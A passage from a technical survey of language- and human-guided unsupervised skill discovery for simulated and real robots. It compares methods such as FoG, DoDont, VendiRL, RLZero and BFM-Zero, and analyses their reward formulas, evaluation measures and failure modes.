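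An alternative is to count kinds of behaviour. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) defines semantic diversity as the range of skill types an agent discovers. A person watches a short piece of behaviour and either marks it as irrelevant or assigns it to a category, such as running or kicking a ball. By this standard, pushing a cube north and pushing it south would normally be one type, so LGSD's arm would have learned very little variety. But the result depends on the categories, and a warehouse operator might reasonably want one for each direction. The experiments simulated the person's answers, so they did not test how far real people would agree.

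### Scoring skills by their captions

In their 2026 work on learning skills from games, Rho and colleagues scored finished skills by the average language distance between captions of their videos. The prompt allowed the captioning model to output "no semantic meaning", and any pair with such a video counted as zero. This kept meaningless movements from raising the score just by differing from each other.

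The penalty is heavy because each of the five skills belongs to four of the ten pairs. With one meaningless skill, only six pairs can add to the average. With two, only three can, and with three, only one. If two methods produce equally distinct skills, except that one method has a single meaningless skill, that method scores 40% lower. A large difference in score can therefore come mostly from how many videos the model could interpret, rather than from how varied the meaningful skills were.

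The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on an ant and a humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. The comparison did not include LGSD. The captioning model was prompted to describe the meaning of the behaviour for the ant and the humanoid, but for the arm it was prompted to describe which region of the table the arm moved over. The arm's semantic score therefore largely measures position expressed in words, much like the descriptions in LGSD's prompts.

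### Choosing what counts as different

Lintunen argues that most measures commit researchers to a single notion of diversity, and proposes the Vendi Score because users can supply their own similarity function. The function must give every skill a similarity of 1 with itself, and the table of similarities between skills must have no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity between caption embeddings meets both conditions, so the score could also estimate how many effectively different descriptions a set of skills produces. Lintunen did not try this, but it would have an advantage over the average distance.

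This example uses two sets of four skills with invented similarities. In set A, two skills share one caption and the other two share another, and the two captions' embeddings are at right angles. In set B, all four captions differ, and every pair of embeddings has a cosine similarity of 1/3.

| | Average language distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set A: two behaviours, each learned twice | 0.67 | 2.0 |
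| Set B: four partly similar behaviours | 0.67 | 3.5 |

The average cannot tell the two sets apart, while the Vendi Score shows that set A contains only two behaviours.

The Vendi Score would still have the weaknesses of the embedding. Captions of the same robot share many words, so their embeddings may be close even when the behaviours differ. If the captions of eight different behaviours had a pairwise similarity of 0.8, the score would be only 2.2. A researcher would have to check the scores against people's judgements before treating them as a count of meaningful skills.

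Lintunen also used the score as a reward, in a method called VendiRL. The agent keeps the most recent path of every skill in memory. As it practises one skill, the program compares that skill's path with all the others, updates the table of similarities and rewards the agent with the Vendi Score of the whole set at each step. The agent can therefore increase its reward only by making the set more diverse, as the similarity function defines diversity.

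In a small two-dimensional world, three functions led to visibly different sets of eight skills:

- Comparing the directions of the paths' average positions spread the skills out at different angles around the centre.
- Comparing the distances between the paths pushed the skills away from each other.
- Comparing how much area the paths covered produced some skills that stayed in a small area and others that ranged widely.

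A combination of the first and last functions produced 16 skills that varied in both respects. This lets the designer control the kind of variety but not particular behaviours, since no function ruled out any part of the world. Comparing every skill with every other also becomes slow when there are many skills, because the time needed to compute the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of skills. Lintunen did not test complex robots or downstream tasks, and notes that several quite different sets of skills can maximise the same score, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

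### Bodies with hundreds of variables

LGSD's approach also has problems with complex robots beyond the impractical number of descriptions. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) worked with a simulated humanoid that has 359-dimensional observations and 69-dimensional actions. They point out that the space of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while meaningful skills occupy only a small part of it.

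The ant's prompt could specify what the designer wanted with a single threshold, y ≥ 0. For the humanoid, no single coordinate separates a punch from a wave of the arm, or a sidestep from a stumble, so a designer would have to work out which of the 359 numbers define each movement. Movements also unfold over time, while LGSD describes one state at a time. Rho and colleagues suggested in the original LGSD paper that future versions could use image-text models and describe whole trajectories.

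## Scoring states as wanted or unwanted, 2024–2025

With LGSD, a designer chooses which differences between states count. Someone who only wants a robot to stop rolling over may find it easier to mark states as good or bad. A score function rates how well each state fits the designer's wishes, and the training program can multiply the skill reward by that score. Two methods built on METRA work this way. DoDont learns the score from videos, and FoG gets it from a chatbot or from CLIP.

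### Eight videos and a classifier

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, introduced DoDont. It uses no language, but FoG took over its design. The designer supplies a few videos of wanted behaviour and a few of unwanted behaviour, usually four of each. A network p(s, s') looks at two successive frames and learns to output 1 for frames from the wanted videos and 0 for frames from the others. Its loss for one pair of frames is

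−[y log p(s, s') + (1 − y) log(1 − p(s, s'))]

where y is 1 for wanted and 0 for unwanted. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the frames come from a wanted video and 2.30 if they don't.

Kim and colleagues first used p as the distance in distance-maximising skill discovery, so that ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ could not exceed p(s, s'). The latent map φ can then stretch steps that resemble the wanted videos further than other steps. But the agent's reward doesn't contain p, so p doesn't guide the agent until φ has learned to satisfy the limit. A four-legged robot trained this way got worse at first and took a long time to stand up again.

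They therefore went back to METRA's limit of 1 for every step and put p in the reward:

r = p(s, s')(φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz

Multiplying the reward by p adds one line of code to METRA. Kim and colleagues also tried adding p to the reward, but none of the additive versions kept a simulated cheetah out of a forbidden area as well as multiplying did. They think careful tuning might make the additive versions work equally well.

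In the main tests, with four training runs each, METRA's four-legged robot mostly learned to roll across the floor. DoDont's robot, trained with videos of running as wanted and random movement as unwanted, ran upright. The videos showed running in only a few directions, but the robot learned to run in every direction. One video of each kind was enough to teach it to run. The unwanted videos also helped, since learning became much slower when the program raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5.

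Kim and colleagues used only eight videos, but the wanted ones came from robots they had already trained for over two million steps on the real running reward, which someone had to write first. For a simulated kitchen, they used an entire existing dataset of recordings as the wanted videos. They say that needing videos from the same simulator is a limitation, and suggest using ordinary videos or videos from a generative model.

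Kim and colleagues also compared the videos with hand-written scores. When one side of the floor was forbidden, a score of 1 for the safe side and 0 for the other did better than DoDont. When the cheetah had to run without flipping, a score that subtracted a flipping reward from a running reward did worse than DoDont. Kim and colleagues suspect that a running cheetah sometimes accidentally triggers the flipping penalty, which makes it harder to learn to run.

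DoDont also depends on good examples. *COLLIE* tested a version that learned from a few labels, which a program assigned to the agent's own behaviour during training. When an ant had to stay in the north, 93.4% of the floor squares it visited were allowed, compared with 20.4% for METRA. When it had to stay within a limited range, the figures were 36.7% and 23.9%. *COLLIE* attributes DoDont's weaker results to its classifier being unstable with so little data.

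### A score from a chatbot or from CLIP

In FoG, Yang and colleagues replace the videos with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses. The reward is

r = f(s')(φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz

The score f(s') is 1 if the agent arrives in a wanted state and α if it arrives in an unwanted one, where 0 ≤ α < 1. With α = 0.1, a step that would earn 2 in a wanted state earns 0.2 in an unwanted one. With α = 0, it earns nothing. Setting α to 1 would reduce FoG to METRA. Yang and colleagues used α = 0 in their main tests.

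When the state is a list of numbers, a chatbot writes f as code. The researchers describe the robot and its state variables to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a function that checks, for example, whether the cheetah has flipped over. The chatbot has to find the right variable and a sensible threshold. For the cheetah, it used the body angle with a limit of 90 degrees, and for an ant that should stay in the north, it used y > 0.

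The published cheetah function returns 1 when the robot has flipped, as the prompt asked. If used unchanged as f, it would reward only flipped states, so the researchers presumably reversed it before training. An earlier manuscript by Yang and colleagues contains a different version, which checks a different state variable and misses flips with a negative angle. A designer who relies on generated code has to check such details.

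When the state is a camera image, CLIP embeds the image and two sentences, one for what the designer wants and one for what the designer doesn't want:

f(s) = 1 if cos(E(s), E(wanted)) > cos(E(s), E(unwanted)), and α otherwise

For the cheetah, the wanted sentence was "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and the unwanted one ended in "flips over". If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the first and 0.24 to the second, f is 1. Only which similarity is higher matters, so f would also be 1 if they were 0.27 and 0.269. The program ran CLIP on every second frame and reused the score for the frame after it. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with METRA.

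### How often the cheetah flipped

Yang and colleagues trained every agent three times. With state variables as input, METRA's cheetah had flip rates of 56%, 56% and 83%, while FoG's had 0% in every run. FoG's ant stayed in the north, and METRA's went in every direction.

The results with camera images show why flips and movement have to be measured together:

| Method | Source of guidance | Episodes with flips | Range of movement |
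|---|---|---|---|
| METRA | None | Over 70% | Wide |
| DoDont+ | Videos relabelled by CLIP | 50% | Wide |
| DoDont | Videos | Over 35% | Wide |
| FoG | Two sentences, compared by CLIP | Fewest of the methods that moved widely | Wide |
| LSD | None | Few | Very limited |
| Score alone (FR-SAC) | CLIP's score as the only reward | Few | Very limited |

LSD and the agent trained on the score alone rarely flipped because they hardly moved. FoG prevented most flips while covering about as much ground as METRA, so by that measure it did not lose diversity.

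Yang and colleagues also tested the hand-written score that subtracts flipping from running, but they give two conflicting accounts of the result, neither of which would count as a success. They write in one passage that the agent hardly moved and rarely flipped, and in another that it moved widely and flipped often.

METRA looks safer when the measure is the share of visited places that are safe, rather than the share of episodes in which the robot flips. *COLLIE* found that 89.2% of the places a cheetah visited with METRA were safe. A robot can flip in most episodes and still be upright in most of the places it visits, though the set-ups may also have differed. Counting episodes is the better measure for a designer who worries about damage from a single flip.

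The comparison with DoDont is not entirely fair. METRA needs a coloured floor to learn different directions from images, because the colours show where the robot is. A classifier trained on such images can rely on the floor's colour instead of the robot's posture. Kim and colleagues had anticipated this, so in their posture tests they gave the classifier images with a plain floor and gave state variables to the policy. Yang and colleagues used images with the coloured floor for both the classifier and the policy, to match FoG's input. Their classifier reached over 97% accuracy on the example videos but gave high scores to flips it had not seen.

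Yang and colleagues also took DoDont's example videos from agents they had already trained with FoG. In DoDont+, CLIP sorted the frames of these videos again, which introduced errors and reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 70%. FoG learned posture better than DoDont from images of a coloured floor, but this doesn't show that it would beat DoDont in the set-up Kim and colleagues designed.

Yang and colleagues also trained a controller on a downstream task, reaching random positions. The controller did better at the start and learned faster with FoG's skills than with those from the other methods.

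### Keeping off part of the floor

In another test with images, the cheetah had to avoid the right side of the floor and a four-legged robot had to avoid the bottom-left area. Only the colour of the floor distinguished left from right in the images, so the sentences named colours. For the cheetah, one sentence described the plane underneath as "Green-Blue" and the other as "Yellow-Orange". Yang and colleagues measured the safe area each agent covered minus the hazardous area it covered.

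Robots trained with FoG clearly favored the safe areas, while those trained with METRA explored everywhere. DoDont worked for the four-legged robot but not for the cheetah, probably because its classifier gave an uncertain score for the starting position. A hand-written score of 1 for safe positions and 0 for hazardous ones did best, as it had in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

The designers knew where each colour was, so these sentences, like LGSD's prompts, indirectly specified coordinates. CLIP becomes useful when the program has only a camera image, or when nobody can write the condition as a formula.

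### Postures that are hard to define

Yang and colleagues tested the second case with a simulated humanoid, using a wanted sentence that described it as "twisted" and an unwanted one that described it as "stretched". They picked ten skills at random from FoG and ten from METRA, paired the videos and asked ten people which of each pair looked more twisted. People chose the FoG video 90% of the time. Both methods had learned to move in many directions.

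They also wanted a running posture, but no existing method could use images to teach the humanoid to stand up, so they hung it from a string attached to its head. METRA's humanoid wriggled in a squat, while FoG's moved in a more natural posture. Seven of the ten people thought FoG's looked more like running.

If these percentages stand for nine and seven of the ten people, the result for running is weak. If all ten people guessed at random, seven or more would choose FoG in about 17% of such tests, but nine or more would do so in only about 1%.

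The twisting result is the best evidence that FoG can use a word nobody has turned into a rule. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also trained an agent with the two sentences swapped, because METRA's humanoid tended to look stretched, and another change to its reward might also have made it look more twisted.

In the simulated kitchen, sentences about a robot arm being stretched, twisted or on the right of the scene shifted the arm's movements to different areas. Yang and colleagues did not find a way to use these skills to solve the kitchen tasks better.

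### Why the score alone was not enough

The agent trained only on CLIP's score had no skill vector and received no reward for travelling. Yang and colleagues attribute its lack of movement to noise in the scores. On recorded episodes, the scores followed the right trend (for example, they fell after the cheetah flipped) but varied a lot from step to step.

Besides noise, the agent's wanted sentence may also have contributed. It described the cheetah as "running normally", but one frame can't show whether a robot is moving, so an agent that freezes in a running posture can earn as much reward as one that runs. FoG avoids this because a motionless agent has φ(s') = φ(s), which makes its reward zero whatever its score.

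The formula for the score was also a problem. Instead of choosing between 1 and α, it turned the similarities c₁ (wanted) and c₂ (unwanted) into a graded score:

f(s) = exp(c₁) / (exp(c₁) + exp(c₂))

Hypothetical similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 give a score of 0.507, and swapping them gives 0.493. With differences this small, the agent would get nearly the same reward whatever it did. Yang and colleagues also tried the formula as a weight in FoG, and it worked badly. This is expected if the formula multiplies almost every reward by about a half, because the agent then trains on something very close to METRA's reward.

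### How strict the weight should be

The cheetah flipped more often when Yang and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.5 and 0.8. But the four-legged robot did better with α = 0.1 than with the strictest setting, α = 0. At 0.1 it never flipped and covered much more ground, while at 0 it flipped less than 20% of the time but stayed near its starting point.

Yang and colleagues explain that setting α to 0 can restrict exploration. A robot on its back gets zero reward for every movement that leaves it there, so it can't learn which movements to favor until it happens to get up. A small positive α gives it a weak learning signal.

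They also tested how much errors matter by reversing the score at random with probability b. More errors led to more flips. State coverage stayed at 29 except at b = 0.5, where it fell to 26.7.

The stable coverage is weak evidence of robustness. With α = 0 and random errors at rate b, the average weight is 1 − b in a wanted state and b in an unwanted one. Apart from the overall size of the rewards, this is the same as setting α to b/(1 − b). An error rate of 0.2 corresponds on average to α = 0.25, and an error rate of 0.5 to α = 1, which is METRA. METRA also covers a lot of ground, so coverage should stay high even when the score carries no information.

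Random errors are also easier to cope with than systematic ones, because they average out over many steps. If CLIP misjudged the same unwanted posture every time, the agent would get its full reward for that posture and could learn to prefer it.

### Two formulas that are not equivalent

Yang and colleagues state that multiplying METRA's reward by f is equivalent to using f as the distance, with the limit ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ f(s'). Kim and colleagues likewise derive their weighted reward from the version with p as the distance. The proof for FoG defines a new map, φ̃(s) = f(s)φ(s). A step on this map is

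φ̃(s') − φ̃(s) = f(s')(φ(s') − φ(s)) + (f(s') − f(s))φ(s)

The first part is FoG's weighted step. The remainder is zero if both states have the same score, but generally not if the agent moves from a wanted state to an unwanted one. The proof also divides by f, which is impossible when α = 0. *COLLIE* uses a similar substitution but calls the two versions only "nearly equivalent". It also assumes that the weight is positive and changes continuously, whereas FoG's score jumps between 1 and α.

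The difference matters most for α = 0. As an example deduced from the formulas, with invented numbers, suppose a cheetah needs ten steps to tip over and ten to get up again, and can also roll along upside down. If f is the distance, rolling upside down adds nothing to the length of a path. Two upright positions 200 steps apart can then be at most about 20 apart on the map, because the cheetah could tip over, roll and get up again. Running upright for 200 steps would therefore earn a reward of at most about 20. The southern half of the floor creates the same kind of shortcut in LGSD.

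FoG's weighted reward avoids the shortcut. Its map follows METRA's limit of 1 per step everywhere, so an upright run of 200 steps can earn a total reward of 200. But the weighting also shrinks negative rewards, which creates a different problem.

### A loop that earns a reward

METRA's rewards telescope, so without discounting, a loop back to the starting state earns zero in total. FoG multiplies each step's reward by its own weight, so the intermediate terms no longer cancel. If steps taken upside down get a lower weight, the cheetah can move forwards upright and backwards upside down, keeping the reward for going forwards and avoiding some or all of the penalty for going back.

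In this second deduction, z has length 1 and every step covers a distance of 1 on the map, either along z or against it. To keep the sums simple, turning over takes no time and doesn't change the position on the map.

| Part of the loop | METRA | FoG, α = 0 | FoG, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps forwards, upright | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 steps back, upside down | −20 | 0 | −2 |
| Total for one loop | 0 | 20 | 18 |

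An agent that repeats the loop five times in a 200-step episode earns 100 with α = 0. If the upright steps of a loop earn U in total, the whole loop earns (1 − α)U, so raising α from 0 to 0.1 reduces the reward for looping by only 10%.

On an open floor, running straight ahead for 200 steps earns 200, which is more than looping earns. But if a wall stops the cheetah after 20 steps, running straight ahead earns only 20 and looping earns 100. Whenever the cheetah has to go backwards, it also earns more upside down than upright, the opposite of what the designer wants.

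A forbidden area can produce the same effect. If z points east, an ant could walk east on the northern side of the border and return on the southern side, where moving west is not penalized.

In a well-known earlier case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides) rewarded a reinforcement learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several such failures to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential, a number assigned to each state.

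*ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that depend only on a progress score before and after each step. Such a reward sums to zero over every loop if and only if it is the difference between a single function's values at the two scores. METRA's reward has this form for a fixed z and φ, but FoG's generally doesn't.

A system for automated microscopy has the same property. It rewards each reduction in uncertainty, multiplied by a weight that grows as the system collects more data. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) points out that these weighted rewards do not add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, so it reports the reward, the final uncertainty and the prediction error separately.

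No skill-discovery paper appears to report an agent exploiting the loop. Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *COLLIE* do not mention it, and FoG's cheetah cannot have used it in the three runs in which it never flipped. These robots had plenty of room to run, and repeatedly turning over and getting up again is hard to learn. A small room or a robot arm with a short reach would be a better test of whether agents exploit the loop.

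*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) instead adds a separate reward for wanted behaviour, learned from people's preferences. The skill reward then telescopes again, but the designer has to balance the two rewards.

The weight could also apply only to positive rewards, though none of these papers tests this. Going back upside down would then subtract the full 20, and the loop in the table would earn zero. This rule can only lower METRA's total, so no loop could earn more than zero.

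### Several wishes at once

Designers usually want more than one thing, so Yang and colleagues extended FoG to use a pair of sentences for each preference, one wanted and one unwanted. A state's score is 1 if CLIP rates the wanted sentence as the better match in every pair, and α otherwise.

Yang and colleagues tested combined requirements on a cheetah that should neither flip nor enter the right side of the floor. It learned not to flip but still went to the right. They found that an agent given several requirements might meet only one, meet none, or stop moving. They think combining requirements restricts exploration too much, and describe the results as preliminary.

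The combined score also gives the agent little information about what it did wrong. With α = 0, a cheetah that runs upright on the forbidden side gets the same zero as one lying on its back there. CLIP is also more likely to make an error as the number of conditions grows. If it judged each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would recognise a state that meets two conditions 81% of the time and one that meets five 59% of the time.

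### What a single state cannot show

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a foundation model is not guaranteed to produce an appropriate score function. They also point out that FoG may miss preferences about how the agent does something, because it scores one state at a time.

A picture of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show whether it is running forwards or backwards. State variables can include the robot's speed, but not whether it has been limping for the last ten steps or has visited the same place twice. DoDont's classifier takes two successive frames as input, which is enough to detect direction but not a limp. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a sequence of states instead.

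## Choosing a skill in words after training, 2024–2025

With LGSD and FoG, a designer who changes the sentence has to train a new agent. Another approach is to train one agent without a task reward, then use language to pick one of its learned behaviours. LGSD's network ψ, which turns a description into a skill vector, already did this on a small scale. Most later work starts from a different kind of reward-free agent, whose skill vectors represent rewards instead of directions of travel.

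### From a reward to a skill vector

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced forward-backward models in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). The policy takes a skill vector z, as in METRA, but training doesn't pay the agent for travelling. Instead, the model learns to predict where each policy leads. Let M(s, a, s') be the discounted number of future visits to state s' if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. Two networks approximate this number:

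M(s, a, s') ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s') · ρ(s')

The forward network F represents the future of a state, and the backward network B represents the ways to reach a state. The term ρ(s') is how common s' is in the training data. Training needs no reward because the program can check each prediction against the next one, since the visits expected from now on should equal the visit to the next state plus γ times the visits expected from there.

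To find how good an action is for some reward r, multiply the visits to each state by its reward and add up:

Σ M(s, a, s') r(s') ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = the average of r(s)B(s) over recorded states

The policy for any z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Given z_r, it therefore chooses the actions with the highest predicted return under r. Computing z_r takes one average and no further training.

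In an invented example, three rooms stand in a row (bedroom, hall and kitchen). They are equally common in the data, and B gives each room its own dimension. The reward is 1 in the bedroom, 0 in the hall and −1 in the kitchen, so z_r = (1/3, 0, −1/3). The agent is in the hall, γ is 0.8, and the policy for z_r moves the agent to the bedroom and keeps it there.

| First move | Expected visits (bedroom, hall, kitchen) | F | Fᵀz_r |
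|---|---|---|---|
| To the bedroom | 5, 0, 0 | (15, 0, 0) | 5 |
| To the kitchen, then back | 3.2, 0.8, 1 | (9.6, 2.4, 3) | 2.2 |

The policy picks the bedroom.

A robot has far more states than any model has dimensions, so B has to compress them. If two rewards have the same average r(s)B(s), they produce the same z and the same behaviour, even if they look very different to the person who wrote them. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain that the best policy for every reward is guaranteed in theory only with unlimited dimensions and data that cover everything. With poor coverage, the models tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

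These models can also fail when the environment changes. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained a model on rooms whose doors moved between episodes. The model averaged the futures of the layouts, so its policies suited none of them, not even those it had trained on.

### A sentence, a video and a skill

A reward is still not a sentence. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, get from one to the other by way of a video:

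1. **Imagine.** A video model turns the sentence into 32 frames showing the agent's own body. The model learned to draw from the agent's recordings, without captions. Its grasp of words comes from InternVideo2, a network trained on internet videos and text.
2. **Project.** For each imagined frame, the program searches the recordings for the most similar real one, using SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. It compares short runs of frames, usually three, to match speed as well as posture. It then looks up the joint positions and velocities that belong to the match.
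3. **Imitate.** The program computes a z for the matched states, and the policy runs with it.

The last step uses the reward formula. Let ρ_E(s) be how common a state is among the matches, and let the reward be ρ_E(s)/ρ(s), which is high for states that are more typical of the video than of the recordings. In the average over recorded states, ρ cancels, leaving

z = the average of B(s) over the matched states

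This average ignores the order of the frames. A video of a robot lying down and then standing up gives nearly the same z as one of it standing and then lying down, since only the velocities in between differ. The method therefore suits postures and repeated movements such as walking better than instructions whose steps must happen in order. Sikchi and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but most of their prompts describe postures or repeated movements.

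They tested 25 sentences on four simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a stick figure. The sentences included "walk like a human", "bunny hop" and "headstand". For each sentence, they made five runs and showed GPT-4o two videos, one from the method and one from a baseline agent trained on the similarity between images and the sentence. GPT-4o chose the video that matched the sentence better.

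| Method | Training for each sentence | Preferred to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RLZero | None (about 25 seconds of computing) | 83.2% |
| GenRL (same kind of imagined video) | 3 to 5 hours | 76.8% |
| Image-text similarity as reward (IQL) | Yes | 51.2% |
| Video-text similarity as reward (IQL) | Yes | 44.8% |
| Video-text similarity as reward (TD3) | Yes | 40.0% |

IQL and TD3 are standard algorithms, used here to learn from recordings. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96 of 125, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for the time saving is stronger.

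A win is also weak evidence that the robot did what the sentence asked. The baseline was weak, so a clumsy headstand could win simply because the baseline didn't produce one. Sikchi and colleagues also measured how well each agent matched the imagined frames, and RLZero scored best on average. But an agent that copied a wrong video would also score well. They tried a third measure, the similarity between a video of the behaviour and the sentence, and found that it was often higher for behaviour that clearly differed from the request.

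### Where the errors come in

The video model had only 43 million parameters and was sensitive to wording. It failed to generate a kick for the walker, a bunny hop for the quadruped and a front roll for the cheetah. Sikchi and colleagues chose their test sentences partly with the model's abilities in mind, so 83.2% is probably too high for sentences a user might think up.

The search sometimes matches the background instead of the body. It can also return a pose with the walker's head and legs swapped, because the two look almost alike. If the recordings contain no cartwheel, the search still returns the nearest match, and the formula for z doesn't account for how poor that match is.

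Even well-matched states may not form a movement the body can perform, and the policy can then only approximate them. But a user can watch the imagined video and inspect the matched states before the robot moves, which is more than most of the methods so far allow.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested a small network that maps a sentence directly to z, much as ψ does, so no video is needed at the time of use. On the walker's seven tasks it won 65.7% of comparisons, against 91.4% for the full method. For "run like a human" it won one in five, while the full method won all of them. Because several values of z can produce the same behaviour, they trained the network to predict a z recomputed from the states in each clip rather than the z that had generated the clip. This gave a single target for each set of states.

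### Keeping close to human movement

For the first three bodies, RLZero's recordings came from an agent that explored only for novelty. This kind of exploration found few meaningful behaviours for the stick figure, and it is harder still with a full humanoid. For the stick figure, Sikchi and colleagues therefore added two million steps from agents trained on ordinary task rewards such as running.

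The method of Tirinzoni and colleagues, FB-CPR, brings in human motion during training. They used about 29 hours of motion capture, 8,902 clips without task labels. The program converts each clip into a skill vector by averaging B over its states. A discriminator then learns to tell pairs of a state and a z that come from the clips from pairs that the agent produces. The policy for z maximises

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + α · Q(s, a, z)

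where Q is the total future reward for fooling the discriminator and α sets how much this counts. Because the discriminator sees z, the agent can't satisfy it with movements that are human-like in general. It has to move like the particular clip that z stands for. The training program also draws some values of z from the agent's own states and some at random, so that the model learns more than the clips contain.

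The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 358 state variables. On 45 rewards, it reached on average 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72%. Meta Motivo also followed 83% of motions it had not seen in training. Fifty people who compared videos found that Meta Motivo and the specialised agents carried out the reward tasks about equally often, but judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialised agents in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how the arms should move, so Meta Motivo's arm movements came from the motion data.

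In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They trained in simulation with about 2.4 hours of human motion, varying friction, masses and sensor noise. The robot then danced, walked in several styles, moved between poses, and sat, crouched or raised its arms when given a reward for doing so. When someone pulled it to the ground, it got up and returned to its pose. Adding two rewards together combined their behaviours, such as walking backwards with raised arms.

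Li and colleagues measured accuracy on six motions. The joint error was about 40% larger on the robot than in simulation with varied physics. By their definition of the error, that is roughly 12 degrees per joint instead of 9. The robot also started from a random pose, which probably explains part of the difference.

Rewards were the least reliable kind of prompt. The program estimates z_r from a random sample of states, so the same reward can produce a different z each time. In simulation, a reward for standing still mostly worked but sometimes gave very poor results. On the robot, one reward for raising the arms led to several different behaviours. Li and colleagues present this as a useful variety of solutions, but it also means that a user who wants a particular movement can't rely on the reward to specify it.

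### Neither model reads sentences

FB-CPR and BFM-Zero accept three kinds of prompt, and a sentence is not among them:

| Prompt | Skill vector |
|---|---|
| A reward function r | The average of r(s)B(s) over sampled states |
| A goal state g | B(g) |
| A motion | A new z at each step, from the sum of B over the next few states of the motion |

Tirinzoni and colleagues leave language to future work, suggesting that a separate model could turn text into a motion for the humanoid to follow. Li and colleagues write that rewards make their policy "receptive to language prompts", but they report no test with language. A person or a language model would first have to translate a prompt into a reward, and generated reward code can introduce errors.

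This was still the usual division in 2026. *CrossBFM* (2026), which transfers such a model from one robot body to another, lists the same three prompts. *OMG* (2026) trains a separate generator that turns language, audio or human movement into motions for a robot to follow. RLZero accepts a sentence but translates it through video, so its forward-backward model never receives the sentence either.

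The translation can only use information that is in B's input. In BFM-Zero, that input describes only the robot's body, so no reward prompt can refer to a door and no z corresponds specifically to "open the door", however accurately a language model interprets the instruction.

### Restricting training or selecting afterwards

Choosing a skill after training takes little compute, and it makes sense when a designer doesn't know in advance what people will ask for or expects their requests to keep changing.

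But a prompt can only select from the skills an agent learned in training, so rewording it can't add missing ones. FB-CPR performs poorly on ground movements and others far from its motion data, and Li and colleagues likewise say that BFM-Zero's scope depends on the motions used in training.

The limit is less strict than it sounds, because skills can be chained, as in MaestroMotif's programs. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) froze BFM-Zero and searched in simulation for sequences of skill vectors that would achieve a physical result. The humanoid lifted a shutter and walked through, and used a cube it was holding to press down a door handle, although its training had included no objects. The search works out which change in z would move the joints in a promising way. This method got the humanoid through the shutter in 7 of 10 runs, while a search over z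 alone never did. With retries, the method solved all three main tasks every time.

Defining each task took up to five hours. An AI coding assistant turned descriptions into measurements, and the researchers revised the measurements that allowed unintended solutions. Swaminathan and colleagues say success still depends on the frozen controller's "behavioral support", and the new results came from movements it could already make.

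Selecting a skill after training also leaves unwanted behaviour in place. If a user picks a z for upright running, every z that produces a flip remains available, and a bad match in RLZero's search or a later controller that chooses its own z can select one. A penalty in a reward prompt has the same weakness because it affects only the z computed from that prompt. In FoG's runs with state variables, by contrast, the cheetah had stopped flipping across its skills.

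No one knows everything in the set, either. Li and colleagues ran BFM-Zero with 1,000 random skill vectors and found that most of the resulting motions differed considerably from the closest training motion. They take this as a sign that the model goes beyond its data, and it does. But it also means that the robot can perform many movements that nobody has chosen or looked at.

Li and colleagues did restrict training for requirements that had to hold whatever the prompt. They wrote penalties for joint strain, contact between body parts and slipping feet, and applied them to every z. The penalties made little difference to the scores in simulation, but the real robot became highly unstable without them.

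## Guidance from human labels, motion data and game rules, 2023–2026

Li and colleagues kept BFM-Zero's robot stable with penalties they wrote as formulas, without help from a language model. Designers can also guide an agent by rating clips of its behaviour, supplying recordings of human movement or having it play a game. Language guidance is worth using only if it does something these methods can't, or takes less work.

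### Safety rules and preferred regions

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, imposed safety constraints while a robot learned to handle objects. Every skill was supposed to respect the constraints, so that a person could later operate the robot safely by picking and combining skills. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn in the real world, where a fall can cause damage. The user writes a cost function c(s) that is zero or negative only in states the user considers safe. Training then has to satisfy, for every skill z,

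C(s, z) = E[Σ γ^i c(s_{t+i})] ≤ 0

The constraint limits a discounted sum of costs, so the designer has to choose the costs carefully. If a safe step has a cost of −1 and a fall has a cost of 5, a robot can fall once, stay safe for ten steps and still satisfy the constraint. If safe steps have a cost of 0, a single fall violates the constraint.

Someone who can't write such a rule may still recognise good behaviour. In Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, a person compares pairs of clips, and a network learns a reward r̂ from the answers, using the same Bradley–Terry model as Motif. The method, CDP, rescales r̂ to lie between 0 and 1 and assigns skills only to the preferred region:

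Ŝ = {s : r̂(s) ≥ β}

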